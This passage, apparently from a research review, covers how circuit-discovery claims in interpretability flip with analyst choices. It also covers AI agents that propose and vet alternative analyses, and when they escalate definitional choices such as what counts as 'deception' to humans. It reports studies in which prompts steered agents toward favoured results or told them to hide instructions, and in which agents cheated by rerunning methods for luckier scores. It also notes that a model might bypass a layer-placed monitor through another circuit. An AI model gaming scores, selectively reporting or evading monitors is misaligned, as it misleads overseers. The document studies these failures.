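The flip rate also depends on how the claim is worded. It fell to 0.395 with a simpler claim that had only two possible versions, and rose to 0.768 with a more detailed one. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" kept it between 0.70 and 0.77. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate dropped to 0.271, meaning that 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible.

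Comparing circuits of equal size also reversed one result. Across all sizes, random circuits seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 0.677. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so it always yields the same claim. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits flipped less often than random ones, at 0.275 against 0.423. The discovery methods do find something, although the claims based on it are unstable.

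### Why the biggest change to the circuit isn't the biggest change to the claim

Mahale also measured which choices most affected the circuits. The combination of ablation operator and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in log circuit size. The evaluation metric accounted for 0.7%, although it had the most influence on the claim. Standardising the ablation operator and corruption would therefore have removed very little of the disagreement between reports.

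This is probably because a claim keeps only a small part of the information in a circuit. A circuit can gain or lose thousands of connections and still be described as "distributed, early layers", while a much smaller change near a boundary can alter the claim. In Mahale's results, every circuit with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, whatever the other settings.

The audit shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Moving from the broadest definition of deception to the middle one lowers the rate by 8 percentage points, from 14% to 6%, which is still above the 5% limit. Adding the intention to mislead lowers it by only 4.5 points, to 1.5%, but takes the model below the limit. An agent that ranked its choices by how far they moved the rate would flag the first choice, when it should flag the second. It should measure how much each choice changes the sentence that the reader will act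 on.

Researchers often estimate the influence of each choice by fitting a statistical model that predicts the result from the options. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the resulting ranking of choices can be inaccurate if the model fits the multiverse poorly. Mahale's reductions avoid this risk because they come directly from pairs of specifications. But they measure how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one axis, whereas an alternative-definition rerun measures what happens when one analyst changes one choice. A choice can alter a particular report and still have a small reduction in the table, because many other choices also alter the claims.

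### How far Mahale's result goes

The study covers one small model and one short task. Mahale planned a second study on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. A larger model has more layers and components on which the claims could differ, but Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would go up or down.

The discarded specifications are a bigger problem for the exact figures. Overall, 52.3% of specifications produced no usable circuit. The sufficiency metric lost 77.9% of its specifications, while comprehensiveness lost 0.3%, so comprehensiveness went from a quarter of the original pool to more than half of the surviving one. The modal share of 0.411 therefore partly reflects which metrics were easiest to satisfy.

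It is safer to read the flip rate of 0.732 as a description of this grid than as a lower bound for the field. Mahale regards it as a lower bound because the software omits some defensible methods, but under the formula, adding those methods would lower the rate if they mostly supported the most common claim.

The specifications also came from a grid that a person fixed in advance, so the study can't show how often an agent would choose each option. Only some of the axes are definitional choices. The metric and threshold help define what counts as the circuit for a task, but the seed is a matter of sampling.

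### Finding the parts that stay the same

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) trace the instability to an earlier step. Most discovery methods score each connection's importance on individual prompts, using activation patching or a faster approximation of it. They then average the scores over many prompts and apply a rule to select the circuit. A small change in the averages can push many connections across the rule's cut-off.

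They separate two sources of instability. Variance is the change in the result when the researcher draws different prompts. Robustness, in their terms, concerns sensitivity to the method, such as using a median instead of a mean or altering the prompts differently. They tested both on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task, with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To measure variance, they resampled the data 100 times and repeated the whole discovery process. Even exact importance scores differed widely between prompts, and faster approximations added more noise. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits.

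This result and Mahale's finding that the seed hardly matters can both be true, because Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits' connections, while Mahale's figure concerns a claim about layers and size. New prompts could replace many connections without moving the circuit from early layers to late ones. The two sources of instability also need different remedies. A larger sample reduces variance, but someone has to justify the choice of method or vary it.

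One response is to report only the parts of a circuit that survive reanalysis. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) does this for changes in the data. The method runs circuit discovery on many random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if it appears consistently. For components that pass, the paper proves that adding, removing or replacing a few examples would not change the decision; the method abstains on the rest. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of definition, such as deciding that fireworks no longer count as explosives, because that could affect far more than a few examples.

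Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varies the analyst's settings instead. The method builds one large graph of the influences between a model's features and then prunes it in several ways. Each connection e receives a stability score,

s(e) = (number of prunings that keep e) / (number of prunings).

Parekh sorts the connections into three groups by this score.

| Group | Stability score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
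| Core | 1 | Report as the circuit |
| Contingent | At least 0.5 but below 1 | Report as possible alternatives |
| Noise | Below 0.5 | Reject |

In one analysis with three prunings, 2.5% of the connections were core and 73% were noise. Across larger tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about one-fortieth the size of the set of connections kept by any pruning, but it carried more than 80% of the total influence. Parekh also tested the core's causal effect with activation patching. Patching the core shifted the output towards the other prompt's answer nearly three times as much as patching the same number of random parts. The method added 5.5% to the running time because it repeats only the pruning. The prompts were all short factual questions, and a score measures stability only across the prunings that the analyst chose.

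Parekh warns that if each pruning keeps a subset of what the previous one kept, the core is just the result of the strictest pruning, and the other prunings add nothing. The settings therefore have to cut the graph in different ways. This warning matters for definitions too.

The three definitions in the audit are nested in this way. Under Parekh's scheme, the 15 transcripts with deliberate deceit would score 1 and form the core. The 45 with known falsehoods but no intent to mislead would score 0.67, and the 80 with innocent mistakes would score 0.33 and count as noise. But the mistakes matter to someone who worries about users acting on false information. Parekh's labels make sense for pruning thresholds because nobody cares about a threshold for its own sake. With definitions, an agent can still report how many transcripts count under all three, but it shouldn't discard a transcript because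 it counts under only one.

### Could different circuits be the same mechanism?

A high flip rate might matter less than it seems to if the circuits are different views of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It tested five Pythia models on a copying task. The input is a series of unrelated words, some of which then repeat, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time. Versions of the task differed in how common the words were in the training data. Circuits were extracted three times per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, giving 75 in total.

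The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that separate groups of components carried out the two rules, and the tests distinguished them.

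Their result also depended on what counts as testing a circuit. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and it hid that several different circuits could do the same job.

Mahale replied by checking whether the IOI circuits behaved alike on individual examples. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time on average, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015. The circuits had similar accuracy, but they weren't right on the same sentences. Mahale concluded that they aren't interchangeable.

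This shows that the circuits aren't all exact functional copies, but they could still share a mechanism. Circuits with only a few connections got about half of the examples right, so many of them may be poor fragments of one mechanism that fail on different examples. Large circuits got about 95% right, which leaves few errors to compare. Testing each circuit's distinctive connections inside the others, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would be more informative.

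The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the discovery method and its settings the same for each model, while Mahale changed the method, on a different task. Both results could be right, because circuits may be interchangeable when only the inputs change but not when the analyst changes the metric or the ablation.

If the objection is right and there is only one mechanism, that would support a claim about what the model computes, but the location given in the filed claims would still depend on the analyst's settings. Suppose a developer reads that the behaviour depends on early layers and puts a monitor there. If an equally good circuit runs through the late layers, the model may be able to do the task without triggering the monitor.

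### When a new definition asks a new question

A deeper objection to the whole method is that changing the definition of deception may change the question, in which case a different answer is no evidence against the original. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) quotes Simonsohn and colleagues making this point about control variables. They write that analyses with and without a given set of controls are "different answers to different questions" and shouldn't usually form part of a robustness test.

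Del Giudice and Gangestad show that including unjustified analyses can hide a real effect. They simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression, then analysed the data in 1,216 ways that a careless researcher might consider reasonable. Many of the analyses used weak measures or controlled for the wrong variables. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant. When they limited the analysis to justified options, 12 specifications remained, which they split into two sets of six because each set assumed a different account of how fatigue relates to depression.

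Real studies have the same problem. In the football project, 29 teams reached widely varying conclusions about red cards. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which much of that variation disappeared once it included only work that plausibly targeted the same estimand, the quantity an analysis tries to estimate. *Visualizing vastness* therefore begins a multiverse by choosing the estimand. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) split one multiverse in two because the statistical models in it had different estimands.

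The audit shows how an unsuitable option can reverse a result. Suppose the agent adds a second fork and counts statements as well as transcripts. With 20 statements per transcript and one false statement in each affected transcript, as before, the three new rates are 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.075%, all far below the 5% limit. Two of the six specifications are now above the limit and four are below. The modal share is still 0.67, but the majority conclusion has changed from "above" to "below". The limit refers to conversations, so the three specifications that count statements don't test whether it was exceeded.

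Del Giudice and Gangestad sort options by whether researchers have reason to treat them as equivalent. Their categories fit the audit well.

| Relation between the options | Example from the audit | How to run the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: same quantity, similar quality | Two labelling models that apply one definition equally well | Together, in one multiverse |
| Not equivalent: one is better, or they measure different things | Transcripts and statements | Drop the unsuitable option or analyse it separately |
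| Uncertain | The three definitions, before anyone explains the limit | Separately, with each result reported under its own definition |

This suggests that a rerun tests a claim if the claim, in the sense its readers will rely on, should hold under both definitions. If the alternative definition gives the claim a meaning those readers have already ruled out, the rerun tests a different claim.

"The model deceives users in 6% of conversations" doesn't define "deceives", and staff could reasonably read the word in any of the three senses. The 1.5% result therefore shows that they can't act on the sentence as written. If the people who set the limit then explain that they meant deliberate deceit, the rerun replaces the original analysis, and the 6% figure has no bearing on their decision. The same rerun can either test the original claim or replace it, depending on whether readers have settled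 on a definition.

The same rule applies to the dispute over head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. Rerunning the analysis on IOI sentences with the other measure of attention would test the "previous-token" label, while rerunning it on ordinary text would test only a broader claim.

Rohrer and colleagues partly defend mixing questions. A multiverse meant to criticise a study can include different estimands, as long as the researchers might plausibly have chosen them. Verbal questions are often ambiguous, so researchers may switch estimands without noticing. Similarly, when an agent makes a decision without reporting it, the reader doesn't know which question the agent answered, and the spread of results shows how much that matters.

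An agent can also protect a claim from a rerun by narrowing it. "The IOI circuit lies in the early layers" implies that the choice of metric makes no difference, and Mahale's results count heavily against it. "With this metric, ablation and threshold, the tool selects mostly early layers" could be true whatever the results under the other 7,560 specifications, but it is much less useful to a developer deciding where to put a monitor. An agent could always narrow its claim this way after an unwelcome rerun, so it should settle the claim's wording, and the decision the claim is meant to inform, before the rerun begins.

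## Letting agents propose and vet the alternatives

The agent in the invented audit can rerun its analysis under "deliberate deceit" only if that definition is on its list of alternatives. A person could write the list in advance, many agents could generate one by analysing the same data independently, or one agent could propose options for another to vet. Apart from Mahale's fixed grid, the evidence on these methods comes from ordinary datasets such as football records, share trades and cancer registries. None of the results below are about interpretability.

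### Lists fixed in advance

With a fixed list, an agent can't add or drop options after seeing the results, and experts can check every option beforehand. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which studies the effect of showing people alternative analyses, uses an expert-validated list. The paper warns that if AI builds the multiverse, researchers could generate many outcomes and pick the one they want.

A fixed list misses the choices that nobody thought to include. Balaji and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried to fit the choices in 207 AI analyses of the football data into 21 slots. Of the 1,120 choices extracted, 33% fitted none of the slots, and the study gives an example of an unlisted choice that shifted the conclusion.

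Lists drawn from human work have similar gaps. In one project, 73 teams of researchers tested whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and the organisers catalogued 166 of their decisions. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 59 of these appeared in the work of only one or two teams, so a list based on common practice would have missed them. Even the catalogued decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variation in numerical results, according to the organisers' report, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*.

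### Many agents working independently

Independent agents can make choices that nobody listed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected 4,946 runs from agents built on four models. It supplied the football analyses for ForkSCOPE. Its other two questions were whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more national TV news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then made every other choice itself.

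Each agent also received one of five prompts. One was neutral, one expressed doubt about the hypothesis, one expressed confidence in it, and two told the agent to search for analyses that supported it. The more extreme of these two added that the user didn't care how the agent did this, and told the agent not to mention part of its instructions in the report.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and scored its methods. After this screening, 3,303 runs (67%) remained. Among them, the share that supported the hypothesis still differed between the sceptical prompt and the most extreme one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for programming.

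The agents produced these gaps through ordinary choices. In the programming data, those looking for support removed outliers much more often. In the football data, the sceptical agents often accounted for repeated observations of the same player, while the others used less cautious methods. The auditor caught some of the steering, excluding more than half of the runs under the two support-seeking prompts, compared with 21 to 23% under the other three. But the runs that passed still leaned in the direction of their prompts.

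Few safety teams would ask an agent for a biased result, so a milder experiment may be more relevant. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents only a short statement of belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

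In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents found similar negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief read this as a consistent pattern, while the other suspected differences between countries and added controls. On this question, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

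A third experiment used the same method as a many-analyst study in finance. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large US stock market fund. For the hypothesis about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates. Both results can be correct, because a higher share price can raise the dollar value of trades even when fewer shares are traded. The agents disagreed about what "volume" meant, which makes this the clearest conceptual assumption in these studies. No other hypothesis depended so heavily on one choice, and for one of them the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variance.

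Discussion between the agents did not settle such disagreements. After two AI reviewers had commented on each report, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. The agents then read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on one measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%, largely because they copied that measure from the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches. Agreement among agents that can read one another's conclusions is therefore poor evidence that a definition is right.

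Running many agents also produces a lot of duplication without covering every option. All 150 agents fitted a trend line. None measured relative changes, as 58% of the human teams in the original finance study had. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to use a trend.

### One agent proposes, another vets

Because most of the 150 agents rediscovered the same forks, Gao and Xiao built a second system in which a single agent lists the options. It starts from a published paper's data and code. A person approves a file that records the paper's main claim, and an agent reproduces the published result. Four roles follow:

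1. A proposer lists every plausible option for each decision, including options it suspects are wrong. It must tie each one to a named file or variable.
2. A vetter rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, and gives a reason. It also chooses the significance test before any estimates exist.
3. An implementer writes a script that runs 100 to 250 combinations of the approved options.
4. A reviewer compares the script with the approved list and recalculates a few results. The process stops until the implementer has fixed or answered every serious objection.

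Across ten papers, the reviewer found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

The ten papers came from a leading management journal. The proposer listed 1,857 options, of which the vetter rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The resulting grids contained 1,755 specifications. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a paper if the effect had the published direction and p was below 0.05. The share of specifications supporting the main results ranged from zero in two papers to 78% in another. The direction of the effect was more stable, and most specifications matched the published direction in nine of the ten papers.

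The published texts mostly didn't discuss the choices that could overturn their conclusions, such as a rule for cleaning the sample or the choice of comparison group. In five papers, the data contradicted an explicit claim about a specific choice. In one of these, 58% of specifications supported the result with the published definition of the outcome, but only 2% did with an alternative definition. But when authors had identified and defended an important choice, the assessment often supported it. It might therefore help for an agent checking a report to start with the choices that the report doesn't mention.

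This doesn't show how common fragile results are, because Gao and Xiao selected only half of the papers at random. Low support can also mean that a study had too little data to reach significance under a stricter test. A result with high support may still be wrong. One paper's result held in 47% of specifications, but 90 of the 91 specifications that supported it also detected an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

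Each assessment cost $28 to $96 and took two to five hours of agent time, while the first experiment cost $1,558 for one dataset. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but listing the forks once is clearly cheaper than having 150 agents rediscover them.

### How many flags are false alarms?

Liu and colleagues, who attempted to reproduce findings from 20 papers on a US cancer registry, also tested whether the reproduced findings would survive other choices. Their algorithm works as follows:

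1. Select up to 20 choices that contributed to a paper's findings.
2. Propose defensible alternatives to each.
3. Rerun the original analysis and check that it still gives the expected result. Then change one choice and hold the rest fixed.
4. Record whether the change alters the finding, narrows it or leaves it stable, or whether the test was inconclusive or impossible.
5. If the finding changes, score the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a major qualification, a loss of support or a reversal.

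Four models ran this algorithm, and two coding agents searched for consequential choices without following its fixed steps. Together they flagged major effects in 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5%).

A coauthor with medical expertise then examined ten of the high-scoring cases. In nine, the evidence did not show that a defensible alternative made an important difference. Two of these relied on an alternative that was probably worse than the original choice, and the other seven only slightly qualified the paper's conclusion. The tenth needed further statistical advice.

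One of the weak alternatives changed a definition. A paper had reported that deaths from bone sarcoma did not fall significantly after the 1990s. The agent replaced the registry's "Bones and Joints" category with a range of codes for the tumour's location, which added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant. This alternative received the maximum score of 9, but the added records changed the patient population, and the registry's manuals suggested that the original category was more suitable.

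Most of the flags were probably false alarms, though ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the unresolved case turned out to be real and the ten were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of real flags would run from about 0.3% to 45%. A second expert might also have judged some cases differently.

False alarms also accumulate when agents test many alternatives. If each test has probability q of raising one, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in k tests is

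1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 2%, the chance is 33% for 20 tests and 91% for 120, as when six agents run 20 each. The real tests weren't independent and nobody knows their value of q, but the registry results show a similar pattern. The agents flagged fewer than one finding in ten, but 19 of the 20 papers had at least one flagged finding. A warning attached to each paper would therefore barely help readers decide which papers to doubt.

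Of the 55 flagged findings, 41 were flagged by only one of the six agents. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different agents notice different choices. But unrelated false alarms would also rarely coincide, so the low overlap fits either explanation. Experts could help distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the flags on the 14 findings that two or more agents flagged are correct more often than the flags on the other 41.

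The expert review covered only flagged cases, so it doesn't measure how many consequential choices the agents missed. Gao and Xiao can't estimate their system's false-alarm rate either. They suggest testing it on findings already known to be robust, on null results and on studies with planted weaknesses. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a related test that makes reasonable changes to an analysis to see whether an agent can reliably tell signal from noise.

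### What makes an alternative defensible?

Gao and Xiao's vetter applies three conditions adapted from Simonsohn and colleagues' work on specification curves. An option must estimate the quantity that the paper's claim is about, use statistics suited to the study's design, and differ from the other options in more than name. Balaji and colleagues offer a useful test for whether two options are alternatives. If one competent analyst could sensibly do both in the same script, the options belong to separate decisions. For example, an analyst can both remove duplicate records and adjust for age, but must either keep or drop a particular outlier in the main analysis.

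Requiring alternatives to measure the same quantity works well for the bone sarcoma case, but is much harder for a conceptual assumption because people disagree about which quantity the claim concerns. Suppose a vetter in the invented audit rules that deliberate deceit is a different quantity from known falsehood. Gao and Xiao's system would label the 1.5% result as a separate question and leave it out of the tally. Both remaining definitions put the model above the 5% limit, so the conclusion would look completely robust. If the vetter admitted all three definitions, one in three would contradict it. By excluding the 1.5% result, the vetter would have settled the meaning of "deceives" without running an experiment, and its reason for doing so would need as much scrutiny as the agent's original definition.

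Vetting can also be too permissive. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that uncurated multiverses can become analytic "black holes", in which enough poor analyses will obscure any result, and they showed this in a simulation of inflammation and depression. Their criticism applies to a system that accepts every proposal, but a vetted multiverse can still give consistent results. In one of the ten papers Gao and Xiao examined, all 216 specifications gave a result in the published direction. Their vetter had rejected about 15% of the proposed options across the ten papers, including the original authors' main choice in three of them. Liu and colleagues' algorithm has no separate vetting step, which may help explain why some weak alternatives reached the expert.

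Human judgement isn't a firm standard for testing a vetter. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training check each of 40 AI analyses for major errors. 78% of the analyses passed by majority vote, but the reviewers agreed only weakly, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI reviewer matched the majority in 28 of the 40 cases. Human analysts also get different results. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five people reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

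Checking each analysis on its own can't reveal selective reporting either, because a biased agent can choose a sound analysis for its result. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, with no significant difference between the opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with those of many other plausible analyses. Their "m-value" is the probability that an analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. When they applied it to the immigration project, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

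### When the proposer and the vetter share a model

In Gao and Xiao's system, Claude Opus 5 proposed and vetted the alternatives in separate sessions, and the vetter was instructed to be adversarial. This makes an agent less likely to defend its own suggestion. It helps less when neither session considers an option, because the vetter rates only what is on the list. The pilot had already shown how strongly a model's habits can limit its choices. Every Claude Opus agent used one family of measures for market efficiency, while 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used another.

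Bertran and colleagues' study has a similar overlap, since its auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models. The auditor excluded 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26 to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may have done better work, since many of the excluded runs from the Qwen models had truncated reports or used the wrong variables. The auditor also excluded 48% of Sonnet's runs under the most extreme prompt, so it wasn't lenient towards them in general. An auditor from another developer would help show whether shared standards account for part of the difference.

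Gao and Xiao made this kind of comparison by repeating their whole procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. The table shows how many specifications supported the published result in the other four.

| Paper | Claude | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Different significance tests |
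| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol judged that no test was informative with so few treated and control units |
| H | 0% | 38% | Different significance tests |
| I | 10% | 46% | GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control for existing trends |

In papers A, D and H, the vetter's choice of alternatives determined much of the result before anyone ran the grid. In paper I, leaving out the option to control for trends made the published result look much more robust than it did in Claude's analysis.

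The models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that Gao and Xiao could match between their lists. They agreed on 74% of the options about statistical methods, but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include. These figures exclude options that only one model proposed, so they understate how much the lists differed.

Gao and Xiao recommend pooling proposals from several models. This should leave fewer gaps, but the longer list could also contain more false alarms for the vetter to reject. When vetting definitions, it would be working in the area where the two models agreed least.

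### What would carry over to interpretability

The basic procedure should transfer well to interpretability agents. An agent can reproduce its original result before changing anything, alter one definition at a time, and keep the list of alternatives fixed once results come in. A separate agent can check that the code for "deliberate deceit" uses that definition. As in the registry study, a rerun has little value if the agent can't first reproduce the number it is testing.

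The results on steering suggest that the wording of a task prompt could influence which definition an agent chooses. Suppose one agent in the invented audit is told that the developer believes its model is honest, and another is told that the developer suspects the model of lying. The first might favour the definition that gives 1.5% and the second the one that gives 14%, and both could still describe their methods accurately. A safety team could test for this by telling copies of its agent opposite things about what the developer believes, then comparing the definitions they choose for the same model. It could also leave the developer's beliefs out of the prompt and have the agent run every approved definition, which would give the agent less freedom to choose among them.

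Standards for vetting will be harder to transfer. Gao and Xiao had three models judge the same kind of statistical choice in four papers. The models' judgments matched on the paper where textbooks give a settled answer and differed on the three where several methods were defensible. Interpretability has fewer settled answers. All the options in Mahale's grid came from published implementations and still led to contradictory claims about one circuit, so requiring a published precedent for every option would not always prevent such conflicts. The expert who rejected the broader definition of bone sarcoma could also consult the registry's manuals, but interpretability vetters have no manual for deciding whether a model that plays a character is deceiving anyone.

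Researchers could measure some false alarms directly by running a vetting system on descriptions of Khan and colleagues' 84 test circuits, whose workings are known. Some descriptions would be correct and others deliberately wrong, and researchers would count how often the system flagged each kind. This would calibrate the system for claims about mechanisms, but not for claims about "deception", because someone would have to choose a definition of deception before any flag could count as false.

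## Which choices go to a human and which are routine

A person should choose that definition, but an agent can't ask a person about every choice. The analyses in ForkSCOPE contained about 18 decisions each, so a safety team that ran 50 similar audits a week would face about 900 questions. The agent needs a rule for when to escalate a choice, which means asking a human to decide it instead of only recording it. It could escalate choices that change the conclusion, choices that involve contested terms, or only those that people haven't already settled for it.

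### Escalating by consequence

An agent can decide which choices to escalate by rerunning its analysis under the alternatives and asking a human only about choices that change the conclusion the reader will act on. This rule tests whether a choice matters instead of relying on opinion, which is a poor guide. Mahale found that the evaluation metric barely affected the size of circuits but affected the claims about them more than any other choice did. The rule also saves the reviewer's attention. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a research agent with seven levels of human involvement, argues that expert judgement is most useful at a few high-leverage decisions and that approving every step would cancel the gains from automation.

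In the invented audit, the agent would ask staff with the 5% limit whether they mean deliberate deceit, but it would have no question for staff with a 1% limit.

The rule depends on the quality of the list of alternatives. Weak alternatives lead the agent to interrupt people unnecessarily, which might have happened in the cancer registry study, where nine of the ten flags that an expert checked did not hold up. The agent will also fail to flag a choice that matters if the list omits good alternatives.

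Under this rule, whether a choice is routine also depends on who reads the report. Suppose the deception rate is 14% if innocent mistakes count as deception and 6% if they don't. Both rates are above a 5% limit, so the choice makes no difference to staff who use that limit. If the report later reaches a regulator with a 10% limit, the same choice decides the outcome. An agent can't ask about every future reader's limit, but it can log the choice and both rates so that the regulator can find them.

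### What a question is worth

Even a choice that changes the conclusion may not be worth someone's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the agent's uncertainty and the stakes against the effort of answering. Let b be the agent's probabilities for what the user might mean, and V(b) the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. A question q has several possible answers y, and each would change the probabilities to b(y). The value of the question is

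VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b(y)) − V(b), summed over the answers y,

and the agent asks if this is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent in the audit has no instructions about what "deceives" means and assigns the probabilities below to the three definitions. A false "above" needlessly delays a release, a loss of 40 in arbitrary units. A false "below" leads to the release of a model that deceives users in the way the staff wanted to prevent, a loss of 100.

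| What the staff mean by deception | Probability | Rate | Cost of reporting "above" | Cost of reporting "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 0.2 | 14% | 0 | 100 |
| A statement the model represents as false | 0.5 | 6% | 0 | 100 |
| The same, made in order to mislead | 0.3 | 1.5% | 40 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | | | **12** | **70** |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to report "above", with an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 from a wrong report. If the staff tell it which definition they mean, it can report correctly and that loss falls to zero. Asking therefore removes an expected loss of 12 and adds a loss of 2, so the agent should ask.

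A rule for splitting very long transcripts might have only a 1% chance of making "above" wrong. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, which is less than the loss of 2 assigned to asking a question, so the agent only logs the choice. Asking breaks even at a 5% chance, since 0.05 × 40 = 2. But small risks add up, and twenty such choices, if independent, have an 18% chance of including at least one that makes "above" wrong, for an expected loss of about 7. Having a person check all 20 in the log would be worthwhile if the loss assigned to that check were 5, although asking about any one of them would not be.

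The calculation assumes that the person knows the answer, but finding the right person can matter as much as deciding to ask. Suppose the agent asks someone who didn't set the limit and who is right only 85% of the time about whether it concerns deliberate deceit. Even if this person says that it does, reporting "below" has a slightly higher expected loss than reporting "above" (10.5 against 10.2, both weighted by the probability of this answer). The agent would report "above" whatever the person said, so asking wouldn't reduce the expected loss. Asking someone who is right 95% of the time would reduce it by 7.9.

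The probabilities, which Dong and colleagues get by prompting a language model, are the weakest part. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the agent in the guessing game knew the full list of possible answers, whereas an interpretability agent has to write its own list of definitions. It may also be too sure of its first reading. If the agent in the audit gave deliberate deceit a probability of 4% instead of 30%, it would value the question at only 1.6 and wouldn't ask it.

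### Why a random seed needs more runs

A random seed can also change a conclusion. Suppose the rate from the audit's probe varies with the seed that sets the probe's starting weights, with a mean of 5.2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about a third of seeds would put the model below the 5% limit.

Asking a human which seed to use would be pointless, because the answer wouldn't help the agent work out what the staff mean by "deception". Averaging over 25 seeds would reduce the standard error from seed variation to 0.1 points.

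The agent does have to fix the number of seeds in advance and report all the results. If it ran ten seeds and reported only the lowest result, that result would be about 4.4% on average, which is below the limit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treated this kind of selection as cheating in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents devised 1,601 methods for training bad behaviour out of other models, and a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score.

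How to handle variation across random seeds is a question for a human only when that variation affects something people care about. For example, a company might train the same model from five seeds and find that two of the resulting models deceive users often while three hardly ever do. The average deception rate describes none of the five, so someone has to decide whether the limit on deception applies to the average, to the worst model or only to the model the company will release.

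### Escalating contested terms

An agent that escalates by kind sends every contested or value-laden term in its main claim to a human, regardless of the rerun results. The best argument for this is that the agent chose which alternative definitions to test, so if no rerun changes the conclusion, the reader learns only that it holds under those definitions. All three definitions in the audit require a false statement, so they would miss a model that misleads by omission, like the one that summarised loan applications.

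The value-of-information calculation can partly account for this. With a 1% limit, the three definitions agree, so a question has no value if the staff mean one of them. But if there is a 10% chance that they mean something else that would put the model below the limit, reporting "above" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the question is worth asking.

Authority is another reason to send a choice to a human, and the calculation doesn't capture it. Whoever defines "deceives" helps decide which behaviour a company will tolerate, and the staff are accountable for that decision in a way the agent is not. They have the right to make it even if they don't understand probes.

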